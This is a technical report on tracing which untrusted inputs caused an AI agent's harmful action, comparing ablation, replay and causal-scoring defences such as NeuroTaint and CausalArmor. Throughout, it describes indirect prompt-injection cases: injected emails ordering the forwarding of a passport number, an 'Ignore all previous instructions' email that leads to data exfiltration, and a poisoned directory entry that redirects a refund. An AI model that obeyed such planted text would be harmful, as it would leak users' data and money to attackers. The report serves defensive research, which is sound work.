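# Finding which untrusted inputs caused an agent's harmful action: removing sources one at a time, and causes that act jointly

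## The question and the terms needed to answer it

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. For example, when a user asks the agent to answer the day's email, the model writes a call to a tool that fetches the inbox, the software runs the tool, and the result is added to the text that the model reads before choosing its next action. This text is called the agent's context, and it contains the user's request, the agent's earlier actions and everything the tools have returned.

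He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, a paper on a defence for such agents, write the loop down in two lines. At step t the context is

H_t = (T_u, A_1 … A_{t−1}, O_1 … O_{t−1})

where T_u is the user's task, the A's are past actions and the O's are observations, meaning tool results. The next action is a random draw from the model's distribution π, given that context:

A_t ~ π( · | H_t)

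The loop ends when the model stops calling tools. Whatever the tools return sits in the same context as the user's request, so any of it can affect any later action. The model samples each action, so given an identical context, the agent may pay an invoice on one run and stop to ask a question on the next. Claims about what caused an action therefore have to be stated in terms of probabilities.

Indirect prompt injection is an attack that places instructions in content the agent reads, not in the user's request. In an example from He and colleagues, a user asks for a summary of the day's unread email and a draft reply to each message, and one message contains an order to forward the user's passport number to a stranger. The user never authorised this. According to *Readable Before Actionable* (2026), whether a text counts as an instruction or as data depends on the user's request and the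 channel through which the text arrived. The model has no built-in barrier between instructions and data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program that an outsider can get to misuse its powers.

### Sources, sinks and a misdirected refund

The terms for tracing such attacks come from taint analysis, a technique for following untrusted data through a program. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) adapts this technique to agents. It defines a source as a tool whose output may contain an attacker's text, such as a web search or an email reader, and a sink as a tool whose use may affect security, such as one that sends mail or runs code.

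Attribution needs a finer unit than the tool, since one email reader can return forty messages from forty senders. A source is therefore a distinct input that the agent read, such as an email, web page, tool result or memory entry. A tainted source is one that an attacker could have written or altered and whose content reached the agent's context before the action. A page that the software fetched and then filtered out does not count. A sink is an individual tool call. *CausalArmor* (2026), another defence, has similar categories, which it calls "untrusted spans" (in practice, one for each tool result) and "privileged" tools (those that write, send or execute).

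The investigator chooses how finely to divide the sources, and that choice limits how precise the answer can be. If all forty emails arrive as one tool result and nobody splits them, the investigator can trace the action only to the whole batch. Memory raises a similar problem. In one case from Cai, Wen and Tang, an agent stores a confidential forecast in memory on the first day and copies it into a report on the fourth. When the agent writes the report, the source of the forecast is the memory entry, and the document it originally came from entered the agent in a different session.

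This report uses one example throughout. A user asks an agent to process refunds. The agent opens a policy page, source A, which contains the rule that refunds go to the address in the supplier directory. It then looks up the directory entry, source B, which contains an attacker's account. The agent calls the payment tool, and the attacker gets the money. Outsiders could have edited either page, so both sources are tainted.

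Neither page contains anything that looks like an attack. A is a rule about refunds and B is an account number. By contrast, *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) describes a case in which an agent reads an email that begins "Ignore all previous instructions" and then sends the user's Amazon address data to an outsider. The attribution method identifies a single tool result as the decisive event, and the injected sentence within it.

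An investigator has to define the harmful effect precisely before testing for its causes. "The agent made a payment" and "the agent paid the attacker's account" are different effects, and the user's own request is enough to explain the first. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for recording agent runs, separates what made a step happen from what shaped its arguments. For the refund, the harmful action is the payment to the attacker's account.

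### Three questions about one payment

A system can determine whether any untrusted input caused an action without identifying the source. AttriGuard rewrites all the tool results together to remove their commanding tone, then runs the model again. If the model no longer makes an equivalent tool call, AttriGuard treats the original call as driven by outside content. *AgentSentry* (2026) explains that inspecting the content alone can't settle the question, because the same action may be a legitimate continuation of the user's request or the result of an outsider's text.

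*Which input or inputs caused it?* Even if we know that outside content misdirected the refund, we may not know whether A, B or the two together did it. This is the attribution question, and it is harder because each added source creates more combinations that could be the cause.

*Who is to blame?* This question concerns people and permissions, and no causal test answers it. The policy page may be one of the causes even if it is the company's own honest text and no attacker touched it. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to pay Alice without supplying her account number, and the agent looks it up with a banking tool. The tool's output has to influence the payment, but the user chose Alice. If injected text in a tool's output changes the recipient to Mallory, the output influences the payment again, but nobody authorised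 the new recipient.

They measured how similar the two situations are on a causal score, which compares support from the user with support from untrusted text. In 24 constructed cases, they kept the action and the permission fixed and moved one needed value from the user's request to a legitimate tool result. This harmless change shifted the score towards the attack-like end in all 24 cases, with both of the models they used for scoring. On average, it shifted the score further than changing the action to an unauthorised one did. The results show that a strong causal signal is poor evidence of wrongdoing, but the cases are too few and artificial to estimate how often such shifts occur in deployed agents.

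A source may also have permission to determine one part of a call but not another. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that must send a contract to Alice and has a trusted directory result, a stale memory and an untrusted note in its context. The stale address has no bearing on the decision to send an email, but it is a competing value for the recipient. They therefore judge the choice of tool and each argument separately, asking which sources had the right to determine each one. Blaming a source requires this kind of judgment as well as a causal finding, and an attacker could also make an innocent source look guilty.

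### Why the log does not name the cause

An agent's log records what it read and did, in order. In the refund case, it would show A, then B, then the payment. They would appear in that order even if the agent had ignored A or read ten other pages in between. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish "used" from "depended on", because software can record that a step received ten items when the step may have depended on only one. They also leave order in time out of their list of relations, since one event following another doesn't establish dependence.

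Tracking which tools feed which others is not enough to identify the cause of a harmful action. Cai, Wen and Tang describe a web page with hidden text that gets a research agent to put a patient's medical details into a memo. FIDES, an earlier system that follows labels along known tool paths, can flag the run because web content reached the report-writing tool, but the same rule would flag honest research, where this happens every time.

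Collecting many logs can also mislead. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, examined 9,199 successful attacks from a benchmark. Responses from online services carried the malicious text in 84.9% of them, and local files and similar carriers did in the rest. This share doesn't show that agents are more susceptible to text in service responses, because the benchmark's designers had put the malicious text there in 84.6% of the labelled tasks. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, the odds ratio was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data show no clear effect of the carrier in either direction.

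Having another model read the log and identify the cause also doesn't help much. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) cites a best accuracy of about 14% for naming the responsible step on Who&When, a benchmark of failed agent runs. Newer models may well do better, but they would still be guessing what the agent would have done without the source, because the log doesn't contain that information. Asking the agent itself is worse, because a compromised model can produce a plausible justification for what the attacker wanted, as He and colleagues point out.

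Logs are useful for ruling out sources. For example, a page that arrived after the payment cannot have caused it. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes a case in which a research agent produced a false report. There were three possible causes: a hallucination by the model, manipulated web pages, and a poisoned document in the agent's knowledge base. The log was enough to rule out the first two, but it did not record the function call that had brought in the poisoned document.

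### Copied content and steering

An investigator might next search the payment call for text from the sources. The attacker's account number is in both B and the call, so B looks like the cause. This kind of search finds content copied from a source into the action's arguments, word for word or in paraphrase. It misses steering, in which a source changes what the agent decides to do without any of its content appearing in the call. Cai, Wen and Tang call copying "explicit content propagation" and steering "implicit control influence". In a simple case of steering, the agent runs a certain tool whenever an email contains the word "urgent", and the email has no other effect.

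Many attacks probably mix steering and copying, because an attacker who wants something delivered usually has to supply a destination. In the main example of steering in *Ghost in the Agent*, a poisoned search result directs the agent to submit its research to an attacker's web address before running any code, and the agent does so. The paper describes the attack as leaving no data footprint at the sink, but the attacker's address appears in both the search result and the tool call. The search result steered the agent's choice of tool, and the agent also copied the address from it.

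The refund case may involve both copying and steering, each from a different source. The agent copied the account number from B. A could only have mattered by steering the agent to look in the directory, which it could do without any of its text appearing in the payment call. A text search would therefore find B but miss A. It could also be wrong about B, if another document contained the same account number and the agent would have taken it from there anyway.

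Whether the attack needs an extra tool is a separate question. He and colleagues distinguish attacks that add a tool call the task never required from attacks that only alter the arguments of a call it did require. The refund attack only alters arguments. Restricting the agent's tools would not have stopped it, because an agent that processes refunds must be able to pay.

### Neutralising and replaying

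The log does not show what the agent would have done if a source had been harmless. To find out, an investigator neutralises the source by replacing its content with a harmless placeholder of the same form and leaving everything else unchanged. For a search result, Cai, Wen and Tang suggest "No relevant information found." The placeholder should fit where the original stood and should not introduce an instruction. The investigator then does a replay, running the agent's decision again from a recorded point, with or without a change to its context.

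Because the agent's next action is sampled at random, a single replay is weak evidence. A more useful measure is the survival rate, the share of replays in which the harmful action still occurs. Suppose the attacker receives the money in 18 of 20 replays with the context untouched, and in 1 of 20 with B neutralised. Then B made a large difference in that context. If the second count were 17 instead, neutralising B alone would have made little visible difference, though B might still have mattered in combination with something else. Some tools, such as Cai, Wen and Tang's NeuroTaint, take a roughly similar approach and probe each tainted source in turn.

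### What the answer is for

A monitoring system that must block the payment has to decide before the money leaves. It can hold the payment on evidence that outside content caused the call, without identifying the source. Results for this approach depend on the test cases. He et al. report that no static attack succeeded against AttriGuard on their benchmarks, using about twice as many tokens as usual. Ahad et al. found that AttriGuard blocked 47.1% of authorised actions and 36.3% of unauthorised ones on their matched cases, a difference they could not distinguish from zero. Their cases vary in whether the user authorised the action, which a test of influence does not measure directly.

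Someone who wants to remove the source needs to know which one it is. In the incident that Cai, Kim and Liu describe, whoever makes the repair has to delete one poisoned file from a knowledge base that may hold hundreds. The source whose removal stops the action is not always the one that most needs correcting. In the refund case, taking down the policy page might be enough to stop this payment, but the attacker's account would remain in the directory for the next agent that looks there.

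An investigator working afterwards has more time and wants more detail. Cai, Kim and Liu look for the line of code through which malicious content first entered the application. In their example, there were 1,895 candidate function calls, and using the log reduced that number only to 1,518. In the refund case, the investigator would ask who changed the directory entry and whether the rule on the policy page is genuine. The investigator therefore needs to know about both A and B, even if neutralising either would have kept the money from the attacker.

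## Neutralising one source at a time

In the refund case, the investigator has two tainted sources, A and B, and cannot tell from the log which of them mattered. The usual next step is single-source ablation, also called leave-one-out. The investigator neutralises each source in turn, leaving the others in place, and measures how much less likely the harmful action becomes. For A and B this takes three measurements, one with the context untouched, one with A neutralised and one with B neutralised. For forty emails it takes forty-one. Testing every combination of forty emails would take about a trillion measurements, which is a strong practical reason to begin with one source at a time.

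NeuroTaint, which Cai and colleagues present in *Ghost in the Agent*, examines the agent's log after the run and reports which source reached which sink. *CausalArmor* describes a defence that runs alongside the agent and scores the sources before a privileged call goes through. Both assess sources separately, whereas AttriGuard, from He and colleagues, tests the outside content as a whole.

### Listing the candidates

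NeuroTaint needs a policy file that names the agent's source tools and sink tools. As the agent runs, it records each tool call and builds a provenance graph, a map of where content came from and where it went. Each node is a tool call, stored with its arguments, its session and the labels of any tainted content it handled. Each edge shows that content passed from one call to another, and is stored with the type of evidence for that transfer and a confidence score.

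The graph also covers memory. When the agent saves text to a persistent store, NeuroTaint saves the text's labels with it and restores them when a later session retrieves the text. In the confidential forecast case, this connects the report the agent wrote on the fourth day to the document it read on the first. When the agent makes a sink call, NeuroTaint collects every source with a recorded path to that call. Retrieving an old note doesn't produce a finding by itself.

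For the refund, the list would contain both A and B. A source on the list could have had an effect, but may not have. Leaving a source off is more serious than including one unnecessarily, because later steps test only the sources on the list. Cai and colleagues define content as tainted only if it came from a tool that the policy file lists as a source, so an incomplete file can exclude a real cause before testing starts.

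### Searching for copied text

NeuroTaint compares the candidates with the arguments of the sink call before it runs any causal test. It has four ways to compare them and starts with the one that takes the least compute.

The first method uses a canary, a unique random string that NeuroTaint adds to a tool's result before the agent reads it. If the string appears in the payment call, the agent almost certainly copied from that result. The method fails if the agent copies an account number without the string. It also cannot be used when NeuroTaint cannot modify the content, as with some live web pages.

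The second measures the longest common subsequence, meaning the longest series of characters or words that appears in the same order in both texts. NeuroTaint divides the subsequence's length by the length of the shorter text, and a ratio of 0.15 is normally enough for a match. Cai and colleagues set this threshold low because tool-call arguments tend to be short. They intend it for fragments such as an email address or a credential that the agent copied from a longer passage.

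The third compares meaning. A small model turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what the text is about, and NeuroTaint checks how closely the two lists align. This can connect an instruction to forward all mail to an archive address with an agent's later remark that copying in the archiving service is best practice. The fourth applies the same comparison to chunks of a few sentences, because one malicious paragraph barely changes the meaning of a long web page and a comparison with the whole page can miss it.

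All four look for copied content, so none of them can detect steering.

### Asking whether the agent would have acted anyway

The causal test, which Cai and colleagues call a behavioural probe, runs only if the agent has reached a sink call, the graph connects at least one tainted source to that call, and all four content comparisons have found nothing. NeuroTaint then neutralises the candidate sources one at a time, each in its own copy of the context.

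A language model reads a description of both versions and judges whether the agent would still make the same call with the same arguments in the version with the placeholder. It outputs yes or no, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a short reason. A "no" counts as evidence that the source influenced the call, and the confidence becomes the source's causal score. After one probe per source, NeuroTaint reports the source with the highest score. It can also report two sources when they caused the decision jointly.

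The judge predicts what the agent would do without replaying the run. One worked example in the paper describes querying the agent again, but the printed prompt asks for a prediction. Judging whether one source caused one call is a narrower task than reading a whole log to find the source responsible. The answer is still a guess about the agent's behaviour, and a judge that underestimates how readily the agent follows a policy page will conclude that the page did not cause the call.

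Cai and colleagues warn that the judge's confidence score is self-reported and not a calibrated probability. If it were well calibrated, the highest score would go to the source whose removal leaves the action least likely. The difference between a score of 0.95 for B and 0.90 for A may reflect only the wording of the two pages.

Probing adds little overhead: the causal queries averaged 457 tokens each, and the whole audit added about a quarter of a second per unit of execution. Cai and colleagues describe the overhead as one extra model call for each sink call, but their rule for several sources requires one for each source, so an agent that has read forty emails would need forty extra calls.

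### What the benchmark results measure

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios that they built across 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, attacker-controlled content is meant to reach or influence a sink. In the other half, a source and a sink may both appear, but there is no flow between them. For the main experiment, they used GPT-4.1 mini as the agent, ran each scenario five times and took the majority verdict.

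NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms, for a precision of 0.921 (the share of alarms that were correct) and a recall of 0.935 (the share of real flows found). FIDES, an earlier system that follows labels along known tool paths, used the same lists of sources and sinks. It found 108 flows and raised 106 false alarms, for a precision of 0.505 and a recall of 0.540. Of the 40 steering cases, NeuroTaint found 37 and FIDES found 17.

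The gap is large, but it comes from TaintBench, a benchmark that NeuroTaint's designers made. They did fix the labels before comparing the two systems, and two of them reviewed every scenario. On ToolEmu, an older benchmark with labels for unsafe actions, the two systems had identical precision and recall. ToolEmu measures something else, so the tie neither contradicts nor supports the TaintBench result.

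The TaintBench labels record what each scenario's designers intended, but an agent may ignore the attack. When Cai and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, NeuroTaint's recall fell to 0.547. They attribute such drops at least partly to stronger models refusing the malicious step, which leaves no flow to find. The recall figure therefore depends on both how often the attack worked and how often NeuroTaint detected it.

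The more important limit for attribution is that results are scored by scenario, and a scenario counts as a success if NeuroTaint detects a flow in at least three of the five runs. The headline figures do not measure how often the top-scoring source was the right one when several were present, so 0.921 is not the probability that a source named by NeuroTaint caused the action.

### When a copied account number ends the search

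In the refund case, the order of NeuroTaint's checks keeps it from testing whether the agent would have paid the attacker's account without A. Cai and colleagues do not discuss this gap, but it follows from the design they describe. The attacker's account number appears in both B and the payment call. If the number is an argument of the call, the longest common subsequence is the entire argument and the ratio is 1, far above the threshold of 0.15. NeuroTaint therefore reports that content from B reached the payment. Because a content comparison has succeeded, the third condition for the causal probe fails and the probe does not run.

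The finding about B is correct but incomplete. An investigator may treat it as the full answer, correct the directory entry and leave the policy page unchanged. If the attacker had also written the rule on that page, agents would keep following it to a directory that the attacker can edit.

NeuroTaint's main example of steering has the same problem. In it, the agent also copied the attacker's web address, so the text comparison should succeed and the probe should not run. Cai and colleagues still credit the probe with the detection. Either the software applies its conditions differently from the written description, or the example simplifies what happened.

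Other defences also start with checks that take little compute. *SIEVE* (Liang, Hu et al., 2026) compares each call with a plan derived from the user's request, and consults a model only when the comparison fails or leaves something unresolved. If the plan listed the directory as the source of the refund account, the attacker's account in B would pass without any causal assessment. Stopping early makes sense for a system that has to decide quickly whether to allow a call, but an investigation should continue after confirming one source, because there may be others. The simplest repair to NeuroTaint's procedure would be to probe every candidate, whether or not its text appears in the call, using a few hundred tokens for each.

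### Measuring how much each source adds

*CausalArmor* has no text search, so it scores every tool result in the context. When the agent proposes a privileged call, the defence separates the context into the user's request, the trusted system material (such as the system prompt and tool descriptions) and the untrusted spans. It then scores the request and each span with one formula:

Δ_X(Y) = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)

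Here Y is the proposed call, C is the full context and X is the part under test. P(Y | C) is the probability that a model would produce Y given C. A large positive score means X made the call much more likely. A score near zero means removing X makes little difference while everything else is present, and a negative score means X made the call less likely.

This is the general leave-one-out score for a model's context. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, used it to find which sentences or paragraphs a model relied on when answering a question. They point out that N sources require N + 1 runs of the model, which can take far more compute than producing the answer did.

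Suppose the agent pays the attacker with probability 0.9 in the full context and 0.05 without B, as in the earlier example, where it paid in 18 of 20 replays with B and 1 of 20 without. Using natural logarithms, B's score is log 0.9 − log 0.05 = log 18, or about 2.89. If removing A lowers the probability only to 0.88, A's score is log 0.9 − log 0.88, or about 0.02.

The logarithm makes the score depend on the ratio between the two probabilities, so a fall from 0.018 to 0.001 also scores 2.89, although the payment was unlikely to begin with. *AgentSentry* instead uses plain differences between estimated probabilities. One of its four scores is the probability of the proposed action in the original context minus its probability once the software has cleaned the suspect content. A difference score would be 0.85 for the fall from 0.9 to 0.05 and only 0.017 for the fall from 0.018 to 0.001.

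Differences are also easier to use with replay counts. If the payment occurs in none of 20 replays without B, the estimated probability is zero and its logarithm is undefined, but the difference is still 0.9. CausalArmor avoids this problem because it takes the probability of the call directly from a model instead of counting replays.

Longer outputs tend to produce larger scores, because the log-probability of a text is a sum over its tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. CausalArmor therefore divides each score by the number of tokens in Y, so that one threshold can work for both short and long calls. If the payment call has 20 tokens, B's score becomes about 0.145. The division cannot change the ranking of sources for a single call, since every score has the same divisor.

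### Using a smaller model as a stand-in

Commercial model providers often do not return the probability of a given piece of text, and running a large model once for each source would be slow. CausalArmor therefore uses a smaller proxy model, by default Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, to score the call the agent has already written. For a context with n untrusted spans, it prepares n + 2 versions: the full context, one without the user's request, and one for each span with that span removed. The refund example would need four versions. The proxy processes all the versions in a single batch.

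As a result, the score measures how likely the payment is according to Gemma, while the agent that made the payment may be Gemini or Claude. To justify this, CausalArmor cites Liu and colleagues, who found a correlation of 0.94 between the scores of 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Those models belong to the same family and the task was answering questions from supplied documents, so the result does not directly cover a proxy from another family that has to score an agent's actions under attack.

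Scores that correlate highly overall can also be wrong for the highest-scoring sources, where attribution most needs accuracy. Liu and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter model's top ten included 85% of the sources with unusually high scores under the large model, so a shortlist of ten would miss the other 15%.

CausalArmor tested proxies from three model families by their effect on security, with Gemini 3 Pro as the agent. Proxies above 8 billion parameters caught most attacks, and those above 12 billion caught nearly all. This is good evidence that a small model can trigger the defence at the right moments, but weaker evidence that it would rank A and B in the same order as the agent itself.

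### From scores to flagged sources

CausalArmor flags a span S if its normalised score exceeds that of the user's request U minus a margin τ:

score(S) > score(U) − τ

The default margin τ is zero, so the defence flags every span that supports the call more strongly than the user's request does. Raising τ makes it flag more spans, and eventually all of them, while lowering τ far enough makes it flag none.

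The table applies this to the refund, using invented figures in which removing the user's request halves the probability of the payment.

| Part removed | Probability of the payment | Score | Score per token (20 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | – | – |
| User's request | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.035 |
| Source A | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Source B | 0.05 | 2.89 | 0.145 |

With a margin of zero, the rule flags B and ignores A. A would join it only if the margin rose above about 0.034.

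After CausalArmor flags spans, a second language model rewrites them to remove instructions while keeping relevant facts. CausalArmor also masks the agent's later reasoning, and the agent chooses its action again. In the refund case, this might achieve nothing even though the attribution is right, because B contains an account number but no instruction to remove. The account number looks like the kind of fact the rewriting model is instructed to keep.

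The published results are still strong for attacks that do rely on instructions. The hardest test used DoomArena, a benchmark in which another language model acts as the attacker, reading the conversation and altering the shop's product database while the agent works. On 115 retail tasks with Gemini 3 Pro as the agent, CausalArmor reduced the attack success rate from 88.87% to 3.65%. In runs without an attack, it lowered the task completion rate from 73.57% to 70.96% and made each run take 1.38 times as long. PiGuard, a trained classifier that looks for injected text, reduced the attack success rate to 5.57%, but lowered the completion rate to 55.13%.

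A low rate of successful attacks doesn't show that the defence flagged the right source. PromptArmor, another defence, has a language model clean tool results without first working out which one mattered. In the standard attack on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, both PromptArmor and CausalArmor reduced the rate of successful attacks on Gemini 3 Pro from 5.06% to 0.11%. In ordinary use, the agent completed 86.60% of tasks with CausalArmor and 77.32% with PromptArmor. This suggests that CausalArmor leaves more harmless content intact, which is indirect evidence that its scores are selective.

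### High scores from honest sources

A legitimate directory entry would also score high whenever the user had not supplied the account number. Ahad and colleagues tested how often this affects a decision. They did not have access to CausalArmor's code, so they rebuilt the score from its published description and applied it to their 24 matched cases. With the margin at zero, moving a needed value from the user's request to a legitimate tool result changed the verdict from "allow" to "flag" in 20 cases with a Llama model as the scorer and in 18 with a Gemma model.

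Changing the threshold did not solve the problem. At thresholds that flagged no harmless cases, the score detected only 12 of 48 unauthorised actions with Llama and 18 of 48 with Gemma. In harmless tasks from an existing benchmark, the user's request outweighed the tool results in 75% of the relevant decisions when the user had supplied the needed value, but in only 16.7% when the agent had to look it up. The sample was only 29 decisions, but it suggests that the pattern also occurs outside constructed cases.

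These findings are compatible with CausalArmor's good record on harmless tasks. CausalArmor responds to a flag with a rewrite that should preserve the facts, so a false alarm often only causes a delay. If an investigator concluded from the same flag that a source caused the harmful action, every false alarm would lead them to blame a harmless source.

### Naming one source or listing several

The two systems also turn scores into answers differently. NeuroTaint names the source with the highest score, which gives a responder one place to start but hides how close the other sources came. If B scores 0.95 and A scores 0.93, the report names only B unless NeuroTaint recognises a joint cause.

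CausalArmor can return no sources, one or many, so it is better suited to cases with several strong influences, but its threshold depends on the user's request. "Process the refunds" gives little support to any particular payment, so a span needs only a modest score to exceed the threshold. If the request specified the amount and the account, the threshold would be higher and the same span might not be flagged. The rule also has no minimum score. If the request scores 0.01 and a web page scores 0.02, the defence flags the page, although removing it would hardly change the agent's behaviour. An investigator can avoid both problems by keeping all the scores and setting a threshold on the effect itself, such as a required fall in the survival rate.

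In the refund example, both systems would identify B but not A. NeuroTaint would trace the action back only as far as the copied account number. CausalArmor would remove A and measure almost no effect, because the agent has already opened the directory and read the attacker's account number by that point. A may have caused the agent to open the directory, but a test that starts after the lookup cannot detect that.

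## Making a replay trustworthy

A replay can measure something accurately and still mislead the investigator, as the late test of the policy page did in the refund case. The result depends on where the replay starts, but also on what the investigator replaces the source with, what happens to the agent's earlier reasoning, and how many times the agent runs.

### Choosing a placeholder

The simplest option is to delete the source, as CausalArmor does when it scores a call that the agent has already written. In a replay, however, deletion leaves a tool call with no result in the context, and the agent may repeat that call instead of making the payment. The source then looks like a cause even if its content was irrelevant.

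An empty result, such as the "No relevant information found" that Cai and colleagues suggest, avoids the gap but gives the agent new information. If it replaces the policy page, the agent may stop to ask the user where refunds should go, which would prevent the payment whatever the page had contained. Better placeholders would be the same page without the refund rule for A, and a directory entry with the supplier's genuine account number for B. The agent could then still make a payment, and the investigator would learn whether B determined only the recipient or also the decision to pay.

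The length of the context may matter too, so one control that Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend is a history with the same number of tokens and turns but inert content. An investigator can also replace the content of a source that could not have mattered, such as an unrelated delivery notice, with the placeholder. If the harmful action becomes less common, the placeholder itself is probably affecting the agent.

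AttriGuard rewrites the content instead of replacing it, in a process that He and colleagues call control attenuation. A language model can make three kinds of change:

- It turns structured data into plain sentences, such as "The amount is 100 and the recipient is X."
- It turns instructions into third-person reports, so that "You should send the report" becomes a statement that the text says the report should be sent.
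- It weakens justifications, so that a payment "required to complete this task" becomes one that the text claims is relevant to it.

With GPT-4.1 mini as the agent, 12.17% of attacks still succeeded when only the structured data was rewritten. Adding the third-person rewriting reduced this to zero. Weakening justifications as well kept it at zero but lowered the share of ordinary tasks completed from 70.59% to 67.65%. If a rewrite is too mild, some of the source's influence remains, so the agent still takes the harmful action and the source looks harmless.

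Like CausalArmor's rewriting, even the strongest of these rewrites is meant to keep facts such as the account number in B, so AttriGuard would probably let the payment through. He and colleagues exclude cases where the user has authorised editable content to fully determine a critical argument, and a refund that relies on the directory may be such a case.

AgentSentry, which cuts out passages that act as instructions and keeps the rest, has a similar weakness. *AgentSentry* reports a test with 36 attacks designed to get around the defence. Of these, 19 worked on an undefended agent, and AgentSentry stopped 17 of those. In the two it missed, the attacker had supplied a false recipient as an ordinary fact. These methods test whether the agent obeyed an instruction in the source. To find out whether the source caused the action in any way, the investigator has to replace the source's facts as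 well.

### Holding earlier steps fixed

AttriGuard keeps the agent's past actions fixed, changes only the tool results, and asks the same model for its next action. AttriGuard calls this teacher-forced replay. If the agent started over instead, it might search in a different order or combine two calls into one. These harmless differences would build up, and the original action could disappear for reasons unrelated to the source being tested.

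Some variation remains within a single step. An agent may propose three independent calls together in the original run but only two in the replay, leaving the third for later. AttriGuard would then wrongly attribute the missing call to outside content. To reduce such errors, it instructs the agent in both runs to make all independent calls at once.

Fixing the history also fixes any earlier decision that the source influenced. In the refund case, the directory lookup stays in place, so neutralising A measures only A's influence on the payment after the lookup. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe this as a controlled direct effect. To measure the total effect, the investigator must restart the agent before it reads A and let it decide again whether to open the directory. Suppose the attacker receives the money in 80% of such runs with A intact and 20% with A neutralised. The total effect is then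 60 percentage points, compared with a direct effect of 2 points (from 90% to 88%).

*AgentSentry* contains evidence that this difference matters in practice. In 48 longer test cases, injected text made the agent collect more information than the user had requested, then send it to the authorised recipient. The final call used the right tool and address, and the harm came from the earlier reading. With the complete defence, 7 of these attacks succeeded, compared with 43 when the defence no longer combined evidence from successive steps. In another 48 cases, where the attacker changed the recipient in the final call, weakening the defence in the same way affected only one outcome.

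If a replay is allowed to continue, the agent may request a page that it never opened in the original run, so there is no recorded result to return. It may also make real payments or send real emails. AgentSentry avoids both problems by reusing saved tool results and stopping each replay before the proposed call runs, but this also prevents the replay from following a new path. Measuring the total effect requires a test environment in which the tools work but nothing leaves the system.

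### The run-forward confound

Free-running replays can also make an irrelevant step look important. To test a step, Causal Agent Replay, the tool Shah describes, keeps everything before it, resamples the step from the same model, and lets the agent continue, so every later step is resampled too.

Suppose a run has three steps, and only the second determines whether the attacker is paid. At that step the model pays the attacker 30% of the time, and it did so in the recorded run. Redrawing the second step lowers the probability of payment from 1 to 0.3, while redrawing the third leaves it at 1. Redrawing the first step also lowers it to 0.3, even though that step is irrelevant, because the second step is then redrawn too.

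Shah's solution is a "point-of-commitment" rule, which selects the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. In this example, it correctly selects the second step. The rule also worked on a synthetic three-step model with a known cause, but Shah did not test it on a real agent failure whose cause had been established independently. The rule selects only one step. For steps that act together, the tool has a separate estimator based on Shapley values, which divide credit among the steps.

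The same confound affects tests of sources. Suppose an investigator restarts the agent before it reads A, and the attack succeeds in 60% of runs whether or not A is neutralised, so A has no effect. The attack succeeded in the recorded run, so using that run as the baseline would mean a success rate of 100%, and neutralising A would seem to lower it by 40 percentage points. A valid baseline comes from untouched replays that start at the same point as the neutralised ones.

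*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026), which repairs failed runs in mathematics, programming and web search, has a related problem. For each step, a language model proposes three corrected versions, and the software checks whether the rest of the run would then succeed. One success is enough to label the step causally responsible. If simply rerunning the later steps would succeed 30% of the time, an irrelevant step would have about a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) of at least one success in three attempts.

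Their replacements can also introduce help that the original run lacked. The model that proposes corrections sees the right answer but is told not to use it directly. In the main experiment, the full method repaired 21.9% of failures on SealQA Hard, a set of difficult search questions. Removing the answer lowered the repair rate on that set by 21 percentage points, which suggests that many of the repairs depended on knowing the answer. Removing it made almost no difference in arithmetic and slightly increased repairs in programming. A successful correction shows that changing a step could rescue the run, but not that the original step caused the failure.

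### Recognising the same action

A replay needs a rule for deciding whether the original action has occurred again. The rule shouldn't require identical text, since the agent may word a payment reference differently. AttriGuard uses a "fuzzy survival" test with three stages. If the replay contains no call to the same tool, the original call fails. If the tool and all its arguments match apart from formatting, the call survives. If only the tool matches, a language model judges whether the original call remains consistent with the user's task, given the calls in the replay.

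He et al. compared this with exact matching. No attack succeeded with either method, but exact matching lowered the share of ordinary tasks completed from 70.59% to 64.71%. Exact matching therefore added false alarms without improving security in this test.

AgentSentry requires every argument to match after formatting differences are removed. If a replay sends the same money to the attacker with a new payment reference, AgentSentry counts the original action as gone. This would exaggerate the influence of the source the investigator neutralised. AttriGuard's language model could also mislead an investigation, because it checks for consistency with the user's task, not whether the same harm occurred.

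For the refund, it is better to use a simple rule that counts every payment to the attacker's account, whatever its reference or amount. Shah also prefers rules to language-model judges for results that people need to trust. The investigator should write the rule before looking at the replays, or they may shape it towards the result they expect.

### Reasoning written under the source's influence

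Agents often write down their reasoning before they act. After reading B, the agent might write that it has found the supplier's account and include the attacker's number. If the investigator then neutralises only B, the agent's note is still in the context, and the agent may copy the number from there. B would then appear to have no effect.

Cleaning a flagged source is sometimes not enough, because the reasoning the agent wrote after reading it can still carry the attack. CausalArmor therefore replaces the agent's reasoning after the first flagged source with a generic notice. Averaged over the models and attacks in *CausalArmor*, this masking reduced the attack success rate from 1.75% to 0.29%. Completion of ordinary tasks was about the same, at 75.11% with masking and 74.61% without it.

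These figures measure how well the defence works, not how accurate its attribution scores are. In the published algorithm, CausalArmor calculates the scores before it masks the agent's reasoning. If that reasoning repeats a source's content, removing the source changes the probability of the call less than it should, and the score is too low. AttriGuard's teacher-forced replay may have the same problem, since the past actions it preserves can include written reasoning. But AttriGuard checks each call as the agent proposes it, so such reasoning has less time to build up than it does when an investigation begins after the harm.

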